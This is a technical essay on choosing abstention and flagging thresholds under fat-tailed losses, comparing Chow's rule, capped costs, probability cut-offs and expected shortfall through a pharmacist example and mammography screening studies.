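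A pharmacist's call to the doctor is closer to a certain transfer. It costs 1 and removes the risk if the doctor's answer is reliable, so calling is the clear choice even when filling the prescription without calling has an infinite expected cost. If the doctor's possible mistakes also had an infinite expected cost, Chow's rule could not rank the two choices.

Millner replies to the arguments about fat tails that an upper limit on temperature does not necessarily limit damage. Most climate models assume that some consumption remains at any finite temperature, and he notes that this holds even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at a temperature that could occur, power utility with η of at least 1 again gives an infinite loss.

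The remaining option is to change the utility function. Millner proposes one that adds a constant ν to a multiple of consumption before raising the sum to a power. This stops the value of an extra unit of consumption from growing without limit as consumption nears zero, so expected values are finite even with very fat tails. In his example, the amount worth giving up today for an extra future unit changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but changes little above 1. Weitzman was therefore wrong to suggest that every fix leaves an enormous number that is highly sensitive to assumptions. But ν determines how bad a catastrophe can be, and Millner says that choosing it is an ethical question about how a society should value catastrophes.

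People's own choices may not reveal how much society is willing to pay to avoid a catastrophe. Millner constructs a society in which everyone's utility has a lower limit but some people are much more risk-averse than others. A tiny, extremely risk-averse minority can make the sum of everyone's utilities fall without limit while consumption is still well above zero. The example assumes that there is no upper limit to how risk-averse a person can be, which one might reasonably reject. Still, it is a reason not to infer society's willingness to pay from a small sample of people or from a government's asteroid budget.

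Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, show that expected utility can rank every possible set of risks only if the utility function is bounded. They add random shocks to a simplified version of DICE and replace power utility with a function that has a floor and a ceiling. At a moderate level of uncertainty, the best policy is to cut current emissions by 9.1%, whether the shocks follow a normal distribution or a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. With power utility, the best cut is 9.2% under the normal shocks, but the model yields no result under the Student-t shocks.

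More uncertainty slightly lowers the best emissions cut in this model, to 8.6%, because people prepare for bad outcomes by investing more overall. Ikefuji and colleagues conclude that policy can be robust even when catastrophes are possible. Their conclusion holds if we accept their utility function, but that function already sets how bad it is to lose everything, which is what Weitzman's question was about. They chose its parameters to match power utility at ordinary levels of consumption. At those levels, losing everything counts for about as much as 85 years of a person's consumption, which is close to Weitzman's λ of 100 for an individual and far below the 1,000 he tried for civilisation.

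### Capping the cost of an error

An engineer could apply the same repair to an abstaining system by counting any error cost above M as M. Take the power-law example again, with a minimum cost of 10 and an abstention cost of 1. Under a cap, the mean cost is 10 + 10 × ln(M/10) when a = 1, and otherwise

10 + (10 / (1 − a)) × ((M/10)^(1 − a) − 1).

The abstention threshold is 1 divided by this mean.

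| Tail exponent a | M = 10 thousand | M = 1 million | M = 1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.91% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.41% | 0.097% | 0.012% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.016% | 0.0005% | 0 |

Nordhaus suggests a test that fits this table. Suppose a city decides how far from a fault line to allow buildings by considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then repeats the analysis including rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance levels off, the tail matters but there is a best policy. If the distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best policy.

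With a = 1.1, the threshold settles at 0.91% as the cap M rises. With a = 1, it keeps falling, but so slowly that the choice of cap hardly matters. Making M 100,000 times larger lowers the threshold from 1.3% to 0.5%, so an engineer who didn't know whether the worst case was ten thousand or a billion could still design a sensible system. With a = 0.5, the same change lowers the threshold from 0.16% to 0.0005%, a factor of about 320. The cap then determines the threshold almost entirely, much as λ determines the answer in Weitzman's model. The published estimates of a for nuclear accidents, 0.6 to 0.7, fall between the last two cases.

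A cap also restores the difference between the heart drug and the skin cream, which disappeared when both had an infinite mean cost. If both have a = 0.5 but the worst cream error costs 10 thousand and the worst heart-drug error costs 1 billion, the error probability at which the pharmacist should call is 320 times lower for the heart drug. That factor depends on the two caps, so it is only as well justified as they are.

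There are sometimes good reasons for choosing a particular bound M on the loss. Weitzman says that a fat tail matters much less when a risk affects only a small part of what a person or society has. A misread prescription usually harms one patient, so the value of a statistical life gives a defensible M, just as a bank's value limits its losses. There is no comparable figure for an error that could spread without an obvious limit.

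Any cap also implies an error probability below which the system never abstains. The loss from an error is at most M, so if p × M is less than c, answering has a lower expected loss than abstaining, whatever the shape of the tail. With c = 1 and M = 10,000, the pharmacist never calls when the chance of an error is below 1 in 10,000. With M = 1 billion, the threshold is 1 in a billion. Millner cites a similar general theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky. If utility is bounded and one option is strictly better than another, changing the outcomes of sufficiently unlikely events cannot reverse the ranking. He concludes that very improbable outcomes do not affect the choice of policy, but how improbable they have to be depends on the bounds and on how close the two options are.

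### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Others would ignore small probabilities directly, whatever the stakes, which is called the de minimis view. One practical argument for it is that nobody can consider every possible outcome, and planners already design for a 100-year earthquake or flood rather than the worst one possible. Ignoring small probabilities also avoids spending a fortune to prevent something with a probability of 10^−1,000,000.

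According to Dethier's *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, Nordhaus and Weitzman agree that nobody knows how unlikely the worst climate outcomes are, but Nordhaus takes this as a reason to leave them out of the calculation and Weitzman as a reason to include them. Dethier concludes that they disagree mainly about which possibilities economists should count when giving advice, and that more data would not directly settle the dispute.

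Weitzman objects that it makes no sense to set a probability to zero just because it is small and imprecise. That seems right, because if a probability is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million, its average is about one in two thousand, and the uncertainty gives no reason to use a lower figure. He also thinks some small probabilities are much better known than others. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid from orbits and past collisions, but warming a planet this quickly has no precedent. By his figures, a 20°C rise is about 10,000 times as likely over two centuries as the impact of a very large asteroid. A cut-off of one in a million over that period would keep his 1% chance of extreme warming in the calculation.

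In an abstaining system, the rule can do the most harm on the inputs that most need protection. Suppose the pharmacist ignores any error probability below 1 in 1,000. A prescription has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that would cost 1 million. The expected cost of filling it is 100, so she would call under Chow's rule, but under the cut-off she fills it. If she does this for 10,000 such prescriptions, she saves 10,000 in calls but loses 1 million on average, with a 63% chance of at least one such error.

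Whether a risk falls below the cut-off also depends on how she groups her decisions. Each prescription's risk is below it, but 20 prescriptions together have a 0.2% chance of an error, which is above it. If she judged them as a batch, she would have to take the risk seriously, even though the prescriptions were the same. Applying the cut-off to her whole career would avoid this problem, but then almost no risk would be small enough to ignore.

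She could apply the cut-off to the cost instead, counting errors of any probability but leaving out the most expensive outcomes. This makes the mean finite but brings back the problem with the cap. If she leaves out the worst 1 in 1,000 errors, the threshold is 1.4% when a = 1 and 0.01% when a = 0.5. If she leaves out only the worst one in a million, it is 0.7% when a = 1 and 0.00001% when a = 0.5. So when a = 0.5, the choice between two cut-offs that both seem negligible changes the threshold by a factor of 1,000.

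## Expected shortfall for one decision and for a year of decisions

Caps and cut-offs limit how much the worst outcomes can count, whereas expected shortfall gives them more weight, up to 20 times as much at the 95% level. A pharmacist who minimises expected shortfall may therefore phone about more heart prescriptions than Chow's rule requires, depending on what she treats as one outcome. If an outcome is the cost of a single prescription, she either follows Chow's rule exactly or phones about every prescription. If it is the total cost of a year's prescriptions, she may become more careful only about the heart drug.

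### When every error costs the same

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, studied classifiers that must always answer and whose errors all cost 1. Let e be the error rate. If e is smaller than 1 − β, the worst 1 − β of the answers include every error plus some correct answers, and their average loss is e/(1 − β). If e is larger, they are all errors and the average is 1. Therefore

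expected shortfall = min{1, e/(1 − β)}.

At the 95% level, error rates of 2% and 3% give shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier with the fewest errors always has the lowest shortfall, so minimising shortfall can't lead to a better choice than minimising errors, and it can lead to a worse one. Every error rate above 5% gives a shortfall of 1, so a classifier that is wrong 6% of the time ties with one that is wrong 60% of the time.

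Zhai and colleagues call this a very pessimistic result, because earlier researchers had proposed training on expected shortfall to help the people a model serves worst. Holland (2024) shows in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* that the result extends to many other criteria, including value at risk. When a loss has only two possible values, the error rate determines its whole distribution, so the classifier with the fewest errors minimises any criterion that never falls as the error rate rises. Some criteria, such as variance, lack this property. Variance is lowest when the error rate is close to 0 or 1, so minimising it may select the classifier that is wrong most often.

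The result does not carry over to every graded loss. Engineers often train the many models that output probabilities on the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two labels have true probabilities of 80% and 20%. A model that minimises its average loss outputs those probabilities. If only the part of the loss above 0.5 counts, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a cut-off of 0.5, the best output is 61% and 39%.

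Chow's rule needs an accurate error probability, and training on expected shortfall can distort it. Suppose the loss is 0.3 for abstaining and 1 for an error. If the true chance of error is 20%, the system should answer, but it will abstain if it uses the distorted estimate of 39%. Training on shortfall can therefore make a system abstain more often for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

### Choosing a model at random

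Zhai and colleagues found one exception to their result, a classifier that answers partly at random. They imagine five models, each correct on 90% of inputs, with at least four of the five correct on any input. Each model alone has a shortfall (the average loss over the worst 10% of inputs) of 1, because it gets all of those inputs wrong. If a classifier instead picks one of the five models at random for each input, its chance of an error is zero on half of the inputs and 20% on the other half. The error rate is still 10%, but the shortfall is only 0.2.

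They built such mixtures by training each new model with extra weight on the examples that earlier models got wrong. On four datasets, three of photographs and one about reoffending, the mixtures had a much lower shortfall than a single model when the tail was small, and about the same shortfall when the tail was large.

The improvement comes from averaging over the models before looking for the worst inputs. But a person who receives a wrong answer suffers a whole error, not a fifth of one. If we count the errors that actually happen, the mixture is wrong on 10% of inputs, like each model, and its shortfall is again 1. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, prove the general result that when the probabilities are known and realised losses count, choosing between policies at random can't give a lower expected shortfall than the best of those policies.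 This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, because at any cut-off the expression for the mixture is a weighted average of the expressions for the separate policies, and each of those is at least that policy's own shortfall.

Averaging first makes sense if the same people use a system many times, because a single model would repeat its mistakes on the same people, while drawing a model at random each time spreads the mistakes out. But Zhai and colleagues point out that someone whose credit card application fails could keep applying until a more favourable model came up. For a fatal mix-up, which happens to a patient only once, realised losses seem the better choice.

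### One prescription at a time

None of these papers deals with abstention, so the following extension is an original derivation. Assume that a correct answer costs 0, abstaining costs a fixed amount c, and an error costs C, which is always at least c but may be random and differ between inputs. Let L be the loss on one prescription drawn at random from all those the pharmacist receives, and let R be the mean loss under Chow's rule, which is the lowest mean loss any policy can achieve.

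Take any policy and any cut-off ν between 0 and c. Every loss is either zero or at least ν, so Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression becomes

ν + (E[L] − ν × P(L > 0)) / (1 − β).

For a fixed policy, this is a straight line in ν. If we choose the best policy at each ν, we get the minimum of a set of straight lines, which is a concave curve, so its lowest point lies at one end.

At ν = 0, the expression is E[L]/(1 − β), and Chow's rule makes it as small as possible, at R/(1 − β). At ν = c, it is c plus a penalty for losses above c, and abstaining on everything removes the penalty. A cut-off below 0 or above c can't do better. Hence

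lowest achievable expected shortfall = min{R/(1 − β), c}.

Sorting the losses leads to the same conclusion. If a policy's shortfall is below c, its tail must include some correct answers, because every call or error has a loss of at least c. The tail therefore contains every call and every error, so the shortfall is the mean loss divided by 1 − β. Among such policies, the one with the lowest mean loss has the lowest shortfall. If a policy's shortfall is above c, the pharmacist would do better to phone about everything.

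Löhr and colleagues note that once the cut-off ν is fixed, the problem splits into a separate one for each input. An intermediate cut-off gives a policy that is only moderately more cautious. At ν = c/2, for example, the pharmacist should phone when p exceeds (c − ν)/(E[C] − ν), which is about half of Chow's threshold. These policies never have the lowest shortfall, because the best cut-off is never an intermediate one.

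To see how abrupt this is, let a call cost 1 and suppose that the pharmacist receives three kinds of prescription.

| Prescriptions | Share of the total | Error probability | Cost of an error | Expected cost of filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98.9% | 0.05% | 10 | 0.005 |
| Hard to read | 1% | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| High-stakes | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1,000 | 0.5 |

Under Chow's rule, she phones about the hard ones and fills the rest, at a mean cost of R = 0.0154. R/(1 − β) equals 1, the cost of a call, when β is about 98.5%. Chow's rule has the lowest shortfall below that level, and phoning about everything has the lowest above it.

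| Policy | Shortfall at 95% | Shortfall at 98% | Shortfall at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.50 |
| Chow's rule, plus calls about all high-stakes prescriptions | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| Calls about everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the 99% level, phoning about the high-stakes prescriptions reduces the shortfall a little, but phoning about every prescription reduces it much more. Rockafellar and Uryasev mention 90%, 95% and 99% as commonly used levels. The pharmacist phones about one prescription in 100 at 90% and 95%, but about all of them at 99%, where her mean cost is 65 times as high.

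Raising the cost of the high-stakes errors hardly changes this. If one cost a billion, she would already phone under Chow's rule, R would rise only to 0.0159, and the switch would come at 98.4%.

Only about one prescription in 100 leads to any cost under Chow's rule, so at the 95% level the worst 5% contains every call and every error. Both carry a weight of 20, which cancels when she compares them, so the high-stakes prescriptions are not treated differently. This result can fail if the costs of calls or correct answers vary by scenario, as they may in breast screening, or if abstaining can do harm, as when a driverless car stops.

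### Averaging in a different order

The calculation above pools all prescriptions and their possible outcomes, then finds the worst share. Löhr and colleagues describe two alternatives that separate these sources of chance.

One is to calculate the expected cost of each input and then average over the worst inputs. Fairness research uses versions of this with groups of people in place of single inputs. If the pharmacist can tell the kinds of prescription apart before she decides, Chow's rule is still best under this measure, because it already gives every prescription its lowest possible expected cost. Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Weighted Classification*, instead group inputs by their correct label, so that the average doesn't hide errors on a rare class, such as an uncommon cancer. The correct label isn't available when the system decides, so Chow's rule need not be best for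 that version.

The other option is to calculate the expected shortfall of each input separately and then average them, which does change the results. The worst 5% of outcomes for one high-stakes prescription includes every possible error, so filling it has a shortfall of 20 × 0.5 = 10. Calling has a shortfall of only 1, because its loss is 1 whatever happens, so the pharmacist should phone. She should still fill the routine prescriptions, whose shortfall is only 0.1 each. This is the selective caution one might expect from a tail measure, and it needs only a modest number of extra calls.

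However, she could get the same policy from Chow's rule by multiplying every error cost by 20. For error probabilities below 5%, the two methods are equivalent, and both lower every threshold by a factor of 20, from 0.1% to 0.005% for the high-stakes prescriptions and from 10% to 0.5% for the routine ones. She would have a reason to do this if she believed that errors were 20 times as bad as the stated costs, but choosing a 95% confidence level doesn't give her one.

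Löhr and colleagues reject this version because small shortfalls for most patients can offset large ones for a few. It also requires the true distribution of outcomes for each input, which is rarely available. They prefer to pool all outcomes, so that a large enough group of bad ones always shows up in the tail. Yet when abstaining carries a fixed penalty, the version they reject can protect the high-stakes patient in cases where pooling does not.

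### The total over a year

In finance, expected shortfall usually applies to a total. Rockafellar and Uryasev measure it for a whole portfolio, not for each holding, because all the gains and losses go to the same investor. The pharmacist could likewise add up the losses from a year's prescriptions and look at the worst 5% of years.

For the expected shortfall of a year's total, calls and errors no longer have the same weight. Phoning about one more prescription adds 1 to the total in every possible year, so it adds exactly 1 to the shortfall. An error makes a year worse, so errors tend to occur in the years that make up the tail.

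The size of this effect has limits. Suppose that filling a prescription has an expected cost of p × E[C] and that errors on different prescriptions are independent. Filling it then adds at least p × E[C] to the year's shortfall, because replacing an independent, uncertain cost by its average can't make the shortfall larger. It adds at most p × E[C]/(1 − β), because expected shortfall is sub-additive and no single decision has a shortfall above that figure. The pharmacist should therefore phone when

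m × p × E[C] > c,

where the multiplier m lies between 1 and 1/(1 − β). In other words, the abstention threshold is c/(m × E[C]), and at the 95% level it can't be less than a twentieth of Chow's.

These limits settle two of the three kinds of prescription. The hard ones have an expected cost of 2, so she should phone even if m is 1. The routine ones have an expected cost of 0.005, so she should fill them even if m is 20. Only the high-stakes ones are in doubt, since m × 0.5 could be anything from 0.5 to 10.

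Suppose she handles 10,000 prescriptions a year, ten of them high-stakes. If she fills those ten, one will go wrong in about one year in 200. Chance variation in the routine errors and in the number of hard prescriptions gives her other costs a standard deviation of about 24, so a year with an error costing 1,000 is almost certain to be among the worst 5%. Such years make up a tenth of that tail, so the error raises the tail's average by about 100. They also displace some milder bad years, which lowers the average by about 4 if the other costs are roughly normal.

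Filling the ten high-stakes prescriptions adds 5 to the year's expected cost but 96 to its shortfall. Phoning about them instead adds about 10 to both. Phoning about all ten and changing nothing else minimises the shortfall, lowering it from about 296 to 210 while raising the year's expected cost from 154 to 159.

The multiplier here is 96/5, or about 19, which is close to its maximum. It is much lower for smaller errors. The following table uses the same approximation, with the other costs unchanged.

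| Cost of an error | Multiplier at 95% | Chow's threshold | Threshold using the year's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 12 | 1% | 0.084% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.1% | 0.0052% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.01% | 0.0005% |

An error costing 10 moves the total by less than half a standard deviation, so a year that contains one has about an 11% chance of being among the worst 5%. An error costing 1,000 is enough by itself to put the year in that group. When the cost rises from 10 to 1,000, Chow's threshold falls by a factor of 100 and the shortfall threshold by a factor of about 1,250. As the cost rises further, the multiplier barely increases, so the two thresholds fall by nearly the same factor.

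The multiplier acts on the pharmacist's estimate of p, so it has no effect when that estimate is zero. Löhr and colleagues showed this with a simulated car that could take a long, safe route or a short one through three hazardous cells, where it crashed on about 27% of drives. A planner that minimised expected shortfall using estimated crash probabilities chose the short route as long as its data contained no crash there. A second planner, which minimised expected shortfall assuming the worst crash probability still plausible given the data, avoided the short route from the start.

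### Which decisions to add up

The extra caution depends on how large one error is relative to the spread of the total loss, which depends on the number of decisions. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that the shortfall of a normally distributed loss equals its mean plus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, which is 2.06 at the 95% level. For independent decisions, the mean grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With enough decisions, the mean makes up most of the shortfall, and minimising the shortfall leads back to Chow's rule.

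The next table keeps the same mix of prescriptions and changes only the number that the calculation adds together.

| Prescriptions in the total | Expected cost of filling the high-stakes ones | Cost of phoning about them | Shortfall added by filling them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 10 | 96 |
| 1 million | 500 | 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 100 million | 50,000 | 100,000 | about 60,000 |

A single pharmacy and a chain that handles a million prescriptions a year should both phone about their high-stakes prescriptions. A national health service that handles 100 million should fill them without phoning, although each patient faces the same 0.05% risk in all three cases. The service's multiplier is only 1.2 because it can expect about 50 of these errors a year, and a number that large varies little relative to its size.

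This assumes the errors are independent. If a confusing new label caused many errors at once, the bad years would be much worse than the average one even for a national service, and the multiplier would stay higher. The upper limit of 1/(1 − β) would still hold, because sub-additivity doesn't require independence.

The length and start date of the accounting period also matter. Suppose the pharmacist chooses in January the policy that minimises the shortfall of the calendar year, and that in June a heart-drug error costs 1,000 despite a call to the doctor. The year's total is now far above the cut-off of about 200, so any further cost, whether from a call or an error, adds to the excess in full. Under the January policy, she would therefore minimise the expected cost of the remaining months. She would go back to Chow's rule and fill high-stakes prescriptions without phoning until the end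 of December. If she instead began a new twelve-month calculation in July, she would keep phoning. It is hard to see why a disaster in June, or the date on which the accounting period starts, should make her less careful in July.

So the choice of total needs its own justification, beyond a general aversion to disaster. The clearest is that one organisation bears all the losses and could fail if too many fell in the same period. An insurer that would be insolvent if a year's claims exceeded its reserves has good reason to look at that year's total.

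This reasoning works poorly for harm to patients. A patient who takes the wrong heart drug is hurt just as much in a good year for the pharmacy as in a bad one, but the shortfall of the year's total counts the harm only if the year falls in the tail. A health service that considers fatal errors worse than their stated cost can raise C for the heart drug and apply Chow's rule. This lowers the threshold by a factor that someone has to defend openly, and the new threshold is the same whether the service handles ten thousand prescriptions or 100 million.

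## Mammography thresholds set by expected shortfall

Unlike the pharmacist's call, which had a fixed cost, the cautious choice in breast screening has an uncertain cost because a woman sent for further tests may turn out to be healthy. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) studies a provider that is liable for the mistakes of the software it uses to read mammograms. In the 2026 revision, software that minimises the provider's expected shortfall flags 15.9% of screening examinations, compared with 0.8% for software that minimises the provider's expected loss.

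This software has no separate option to abstain. It either clears an examination or flags it, and a flag sends the woman for a work-up, such as more imaging or a biopsy. A flag resembles the pharmacist's call because a further test then settles whether she has cancer. But a flag is also an answer, and it is wrong if she has no cancer. Every call added to the pharmacist's loss, whereas the provider's loss here comes only from false positives (flags on women without cancer) and missed cancers.

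A "rule-out" device is closer to abstaining. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) use 114,229 mammograms from a single site to study how to set the threshold for such a device. Their software clears the examinations with the lowest risk scores on its own and leaves the rest to radiologists.

### How the worst scenarios set the threshold

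Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's subject is liability insurance for algorithms. They point out that a single model replaces many human decision-makers who differ from one another, and that its error rates on a given set of data are known in advance. What remains uncertain is mostly what the errors will cost. They represent this with 1,000 scenarios, each with its own cost F for a false positive and M for a missed cancer. The annual loss in a scenario is

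number of false positives × F + number of missed cancers × M.

Lowering the threshold increases the first number and reduces the second. The best threshold minimises the expected shortfall of the annual loss, which at the 95% level is the average loss over the worst 50 of the 1,000 scenarios.

Their first theorem says where that threshold lies. Let F* and M* be the average costs of a false positive and a missed cancer within the worst scenarios only. The software should flag an examination when the probability of cancer p satisfies

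p > F* / (F* + M*).

To justify a flag, the probability of cancer must exceed the false-positive cost as a share of the two costs combined, with both averaged over the worst scenarios. Flagging one more woman adds F* to the average loss in a bad year if she is healthy, which has probability 1 − p, and prevents a loss of M* if she has cancer, which has probability p. The flag is worthwhile when p × M* is greater than (1 − p) × F*, which rearranges to the condition above. Averaging over all 1,000 scenarios instead gives the expected-loss rule. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%, which maximises accuracy.

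The formula is partly circular, because the threshold affects which years are the worst. If the software flags almost nobody, the worst years are those when missed cancers are expensive, but if it flags almost everybody, they are those when false positives are expensive. The best threshold has to be consistent with the set of worst years it produces.

A provider can therefore be extremely averse to bad years and still have no reason to change the threshold. Suppose a missed cancer always costs ten times as much as a false positive, but both costs can double or increase a hundredfold together, perhaps because legal costs rise. Then F*/(F* + M*) is 1/11 at every confidence level. A threshold of 1/11 minimises the loss in each scenario separately, so the weighting of the scenarios doesn't matter. It would still be the best threshold if the factor multiplying both costs had an infinite mean.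 The pharmacist's threshold fell to zero when her error costs had an infinite mean, but only because the cost of a call stayed at 1.

If the two costs don't rise and fall together, greater aversion to bad years can raise or lower the threshold. The following invented example has three kinds of year.

| Kind of year | Share of years | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
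| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 10 |
| High awards for missed cancers | 9% | 1 | 100 |
| High awards for missed cancers and for needless biopsies | 1% | 20 | 100 |

Averaged over all years, a false positive costs 1.19 and a missed cancer 19, so the threshold is 5.9%. Over the worst 10% of years, the costs are 2.9 and 100, and the threshold falls to 2.8%. Over the worst 1%, the costs are 20 and 100, and the threshold rises to 16.7%. A provider that became steadily more worried about bad years would first flag more women and then far fewer. The limit of 20 on the pharmacist's multiplier doesn't prevent this, because at the 95% level the limit now applies to each cost separately rather than to their ratio.

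### Screening and diagnosis

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki apply the model to screening, where few women have cancer, and to diagnosis, where cancer is much more common because the women usually have a symptom or a suspicious earlier result. In both settings, a missed cancer costs the provider on average about ten times as much as a false positive. In the worst scenarios, it costs 82 times as much in screening and 44 times in diagnosis. The thresholds in the table follow from those ratios.

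| Setting | What the threshold minimises | Cost of a missed cancer, in false positives | Threshold | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Expected shortfall | 82 | 1.2% | 15.9% |
| Screening | Expected loss | about 10 | about 9% | 0.8% |
| Screening | Number of errors | 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
| Diagnosis | Expected shortfall | 44 | 2.2% | 71.0% |
| Diagnosis | Expected loss | about 10 | about 9% | 36.8% |
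| Diagnosis | Number of errors | 1 | 50% | 11.85% |

The accuracy rows show that a plain error count works badly for a rare disease. When fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, a rule that clears nearly everyone makes very few errors.

Moving from expected loss to expected shortfall multiplies the share flagged by about 20 in screening and by 1.9 in diagnosis. Part of the difference arises because the threshold falls by a factor of about 7.5 in screening but only 4 in diagnosis. The rest comes from the mix of patients. Over a third of diagnostic examinations are already above the 9% threshold, so the share flagged there cannot grow much more than twofold. The change still affects a larger share of examinations in diagnosis (34%) than in screening (15%).

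A simple model reproduces the three screening shares and roughly estimates how many cancers each threshold finds. It assumes that the software's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for women with cancer and one for women without, that 0.8% of the women have cancer, and that a woman with cancer scores higher than a woman without it 85% of the time. Cost ratios of 82, 10 and 1 then lead to flagged shares of 15.9%, 0.8% and 0.01%. The 0.8% and 85% are reconstructed here to match the published shares, so the figures derived from them below are approximate.

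In a group of 10,000 women, 80 would have cancer. The expected-loss threshold finds 13 of them, a sensitivity of 16%, with 71 false positives. The shortfall threshold finds 54, a sensitivity of 67%, with about 1,540 false positives. The threshold that maximises accuracy finds none in most groups of this size.

The shortfall threshold substantially reduces the provider's losses in bad years. In the scenarios that are worst under this threshold, the expected-loss threshold would cost the provider about 50% more, and the accuracy threshold about 80% more. The penalty for using either of the other thresholds is at least this large, because each costs at least as much in its own worst scenarios as it does in these.

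#### Whether a large provider should be as cautious

The mammography threshold doesn't depend on the number of examinations, unlike the pharmacist's extra caution, which faded as the number of prescriptions grew. If a bad scenario is a year in which courts raise all awards, every missed cancer that year costs more, so a national programme has the same ratio of 82 as a small clinic.

Chance variation in individual claims also makes some years bad, but it averages out for a large provider. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim, so 10,000 examinations at the expected-loss threshold would lead to only about 1.3 paid claims. Whether the ratio of 82 also holds for large providers therefore depends on how much of the variation comes from chance and how much from general changes in awards.

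The model also assigns one cost to all missed cancers in a scenario, so it lowers the threshold as much for a slow-growing tumour as for an aggressive one. Like Chow's rule with a single average cost, it can't identify the examinations where an error would do the most harm.

### Counting the harm to patients

The costs in the model are the provider's financial losses. A missed cancer that leads to no claim may shorten a woman's life and cost the provider nothing. Comparing 0.8% with 15.9% therefore compares two ways of protecting the provider, and neither applies Chow's rule to the full cost of an error. A fair comparison would set the shortfall threshold against an expected-cost rule that includes the harm to patients.

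The claim rate gives a rough idea of how much difference that would make. If we assume for simplicity that paid claims are the provider's only cost from missed cancers, the average ratio of 10 counts 2% of missed cancers at the average payment and the other 98% at zero. Counting all of them at the average payment would raise the ratio to 500 and lower the threshold to 0.2%. A ratio of 500 is probably too high, since the women who win claims are likely to be among the worst harmed. But the ratio would reach 82 if the average missed cancer caused only 16% of the harm that the average payment compensates, or 33% if the harm to healthy women doubled the cost of a false positive.

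Another approach is to infer the value of finding a cancer from what radiologists do. In *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) assume that radiologists in a large trial of digital mammography flagged the right share of examinations. They then use the trade-off at that point to estimate how many false positives the radiologists would accept to find one more cancer. Their estimates range from 66 to 227, and they favour 162. At that ratio, the threshold is 0.6%, almost the same as the share of women in the trial who had cancer, so an expected-cost rule would flag any examination that made cancer more likely than average.

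Dutch radiologists use a different recall threshold. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 of them to rate how suspicious each examination looked on a continuous scale during their normal work. The researchers collected 40,829 readings and checked five years later which women had developed cancer within two years. The radiologists had flagged 2.26% of the examinations. The researchers could move the cut-off along the scale to estimate what the radiologists would have found at a higher or lower rate.

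Flagging an extra 0.5% of examinations would find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000, or one for every 35 additional false positives. Flagging 0.5% fewer would miss 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 and avoid about 18 false positives for each additional cancer missed. If the Dutch rate is right, finding a cancer is worth between 18 and 35 false positives.

The next table uses the reconstructed screening model to show what an expected-cost rule would do at each of these values.

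| Value of finding a cancer, in false positives | Source of the value | Threshold | Share flagged | Share of cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider's average liability | 9% | 0.8% | 16% |
| 18 | Dutch practice, lower end | 5.3% | 2.2% | 28% |
| 35 | Dutch practice, upper end | 2.8% | 5.8% | 45% |
| 82 | Provider's liability in the worst scenarios | 1.2% | 15.9% | 67% |
| 162 | Preferred estimate of Abbey and colleagues | 0.6% | 30% | 82% |

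With the estimate that Abbey and colleagues prefer, the expected-cost rule is more cautious than the shortfall rule, even though it gives no extra weight to bad years. With the Dutch values, the expected-cost rule produces between a tenth and a third of the increase from 0.8% to 15.9%, and the rest is more caution than the harm to patients justifies.

Both sets of values assume that current practice is right, which a better threshold is partly meant to test. Fear of lawsuits may also influence how many examinations radiologists flag, in which case 162 includes some of the liability it is meant to replace. Van der Waal and colleagues judged the Dutch rate by where the gains in detection begin to level off, and did not assign a value to a missed cancer. They warn against applying their result elsewhere, and cite American studies that put the best recall rate at 7% to 9% or at 12% to 14%.

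A more direct estimate would start from the harms. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a 2024 review for the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, puts the loss in quality of life after a false positive at 0.03 to 0.04, on a scale where full health is 1. If that loss lasts a year, a false positive takes away about 0.035 years of healthy life. With the provider's average ratio of 10, a missed cancer is then equivalent to losing about four months of healthy life, and with the ratio of 82, almost three years.

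The answer depends on how long the distress lasts and how often an earlier diagnosis would have saved a life. Suppose, for illustration, that one missed cancer in ten leads to a death that detection would have prevented, and that each such death means a loss of 15 years of healthy life. A missed cancer then means an average loss of 1.5 years. That is 43 times the loss from a false positive if the effects of the false positive last a year, and about 170 times if they last three months. A ratio of 43 would justify about half of the extra flags, and a ratio of 170 would justify all of them and more.

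### What the extra false positives cost

In the reconstructed model, moving from the expected-loss threshold to the shortfall threshold finds 41 more cancers in 10,000 examinations and adds about 1,470 false positives. That is an average of 36 false positives for each extra cancer, although the last few cancers found come with 82 each. The shortfall threshold is the better of the two only if finding a cancer is worth more than 36 false positives. The Dutch values of 18 to 35 are all below this figure, and the range of 66 to 227 is entirely above it.

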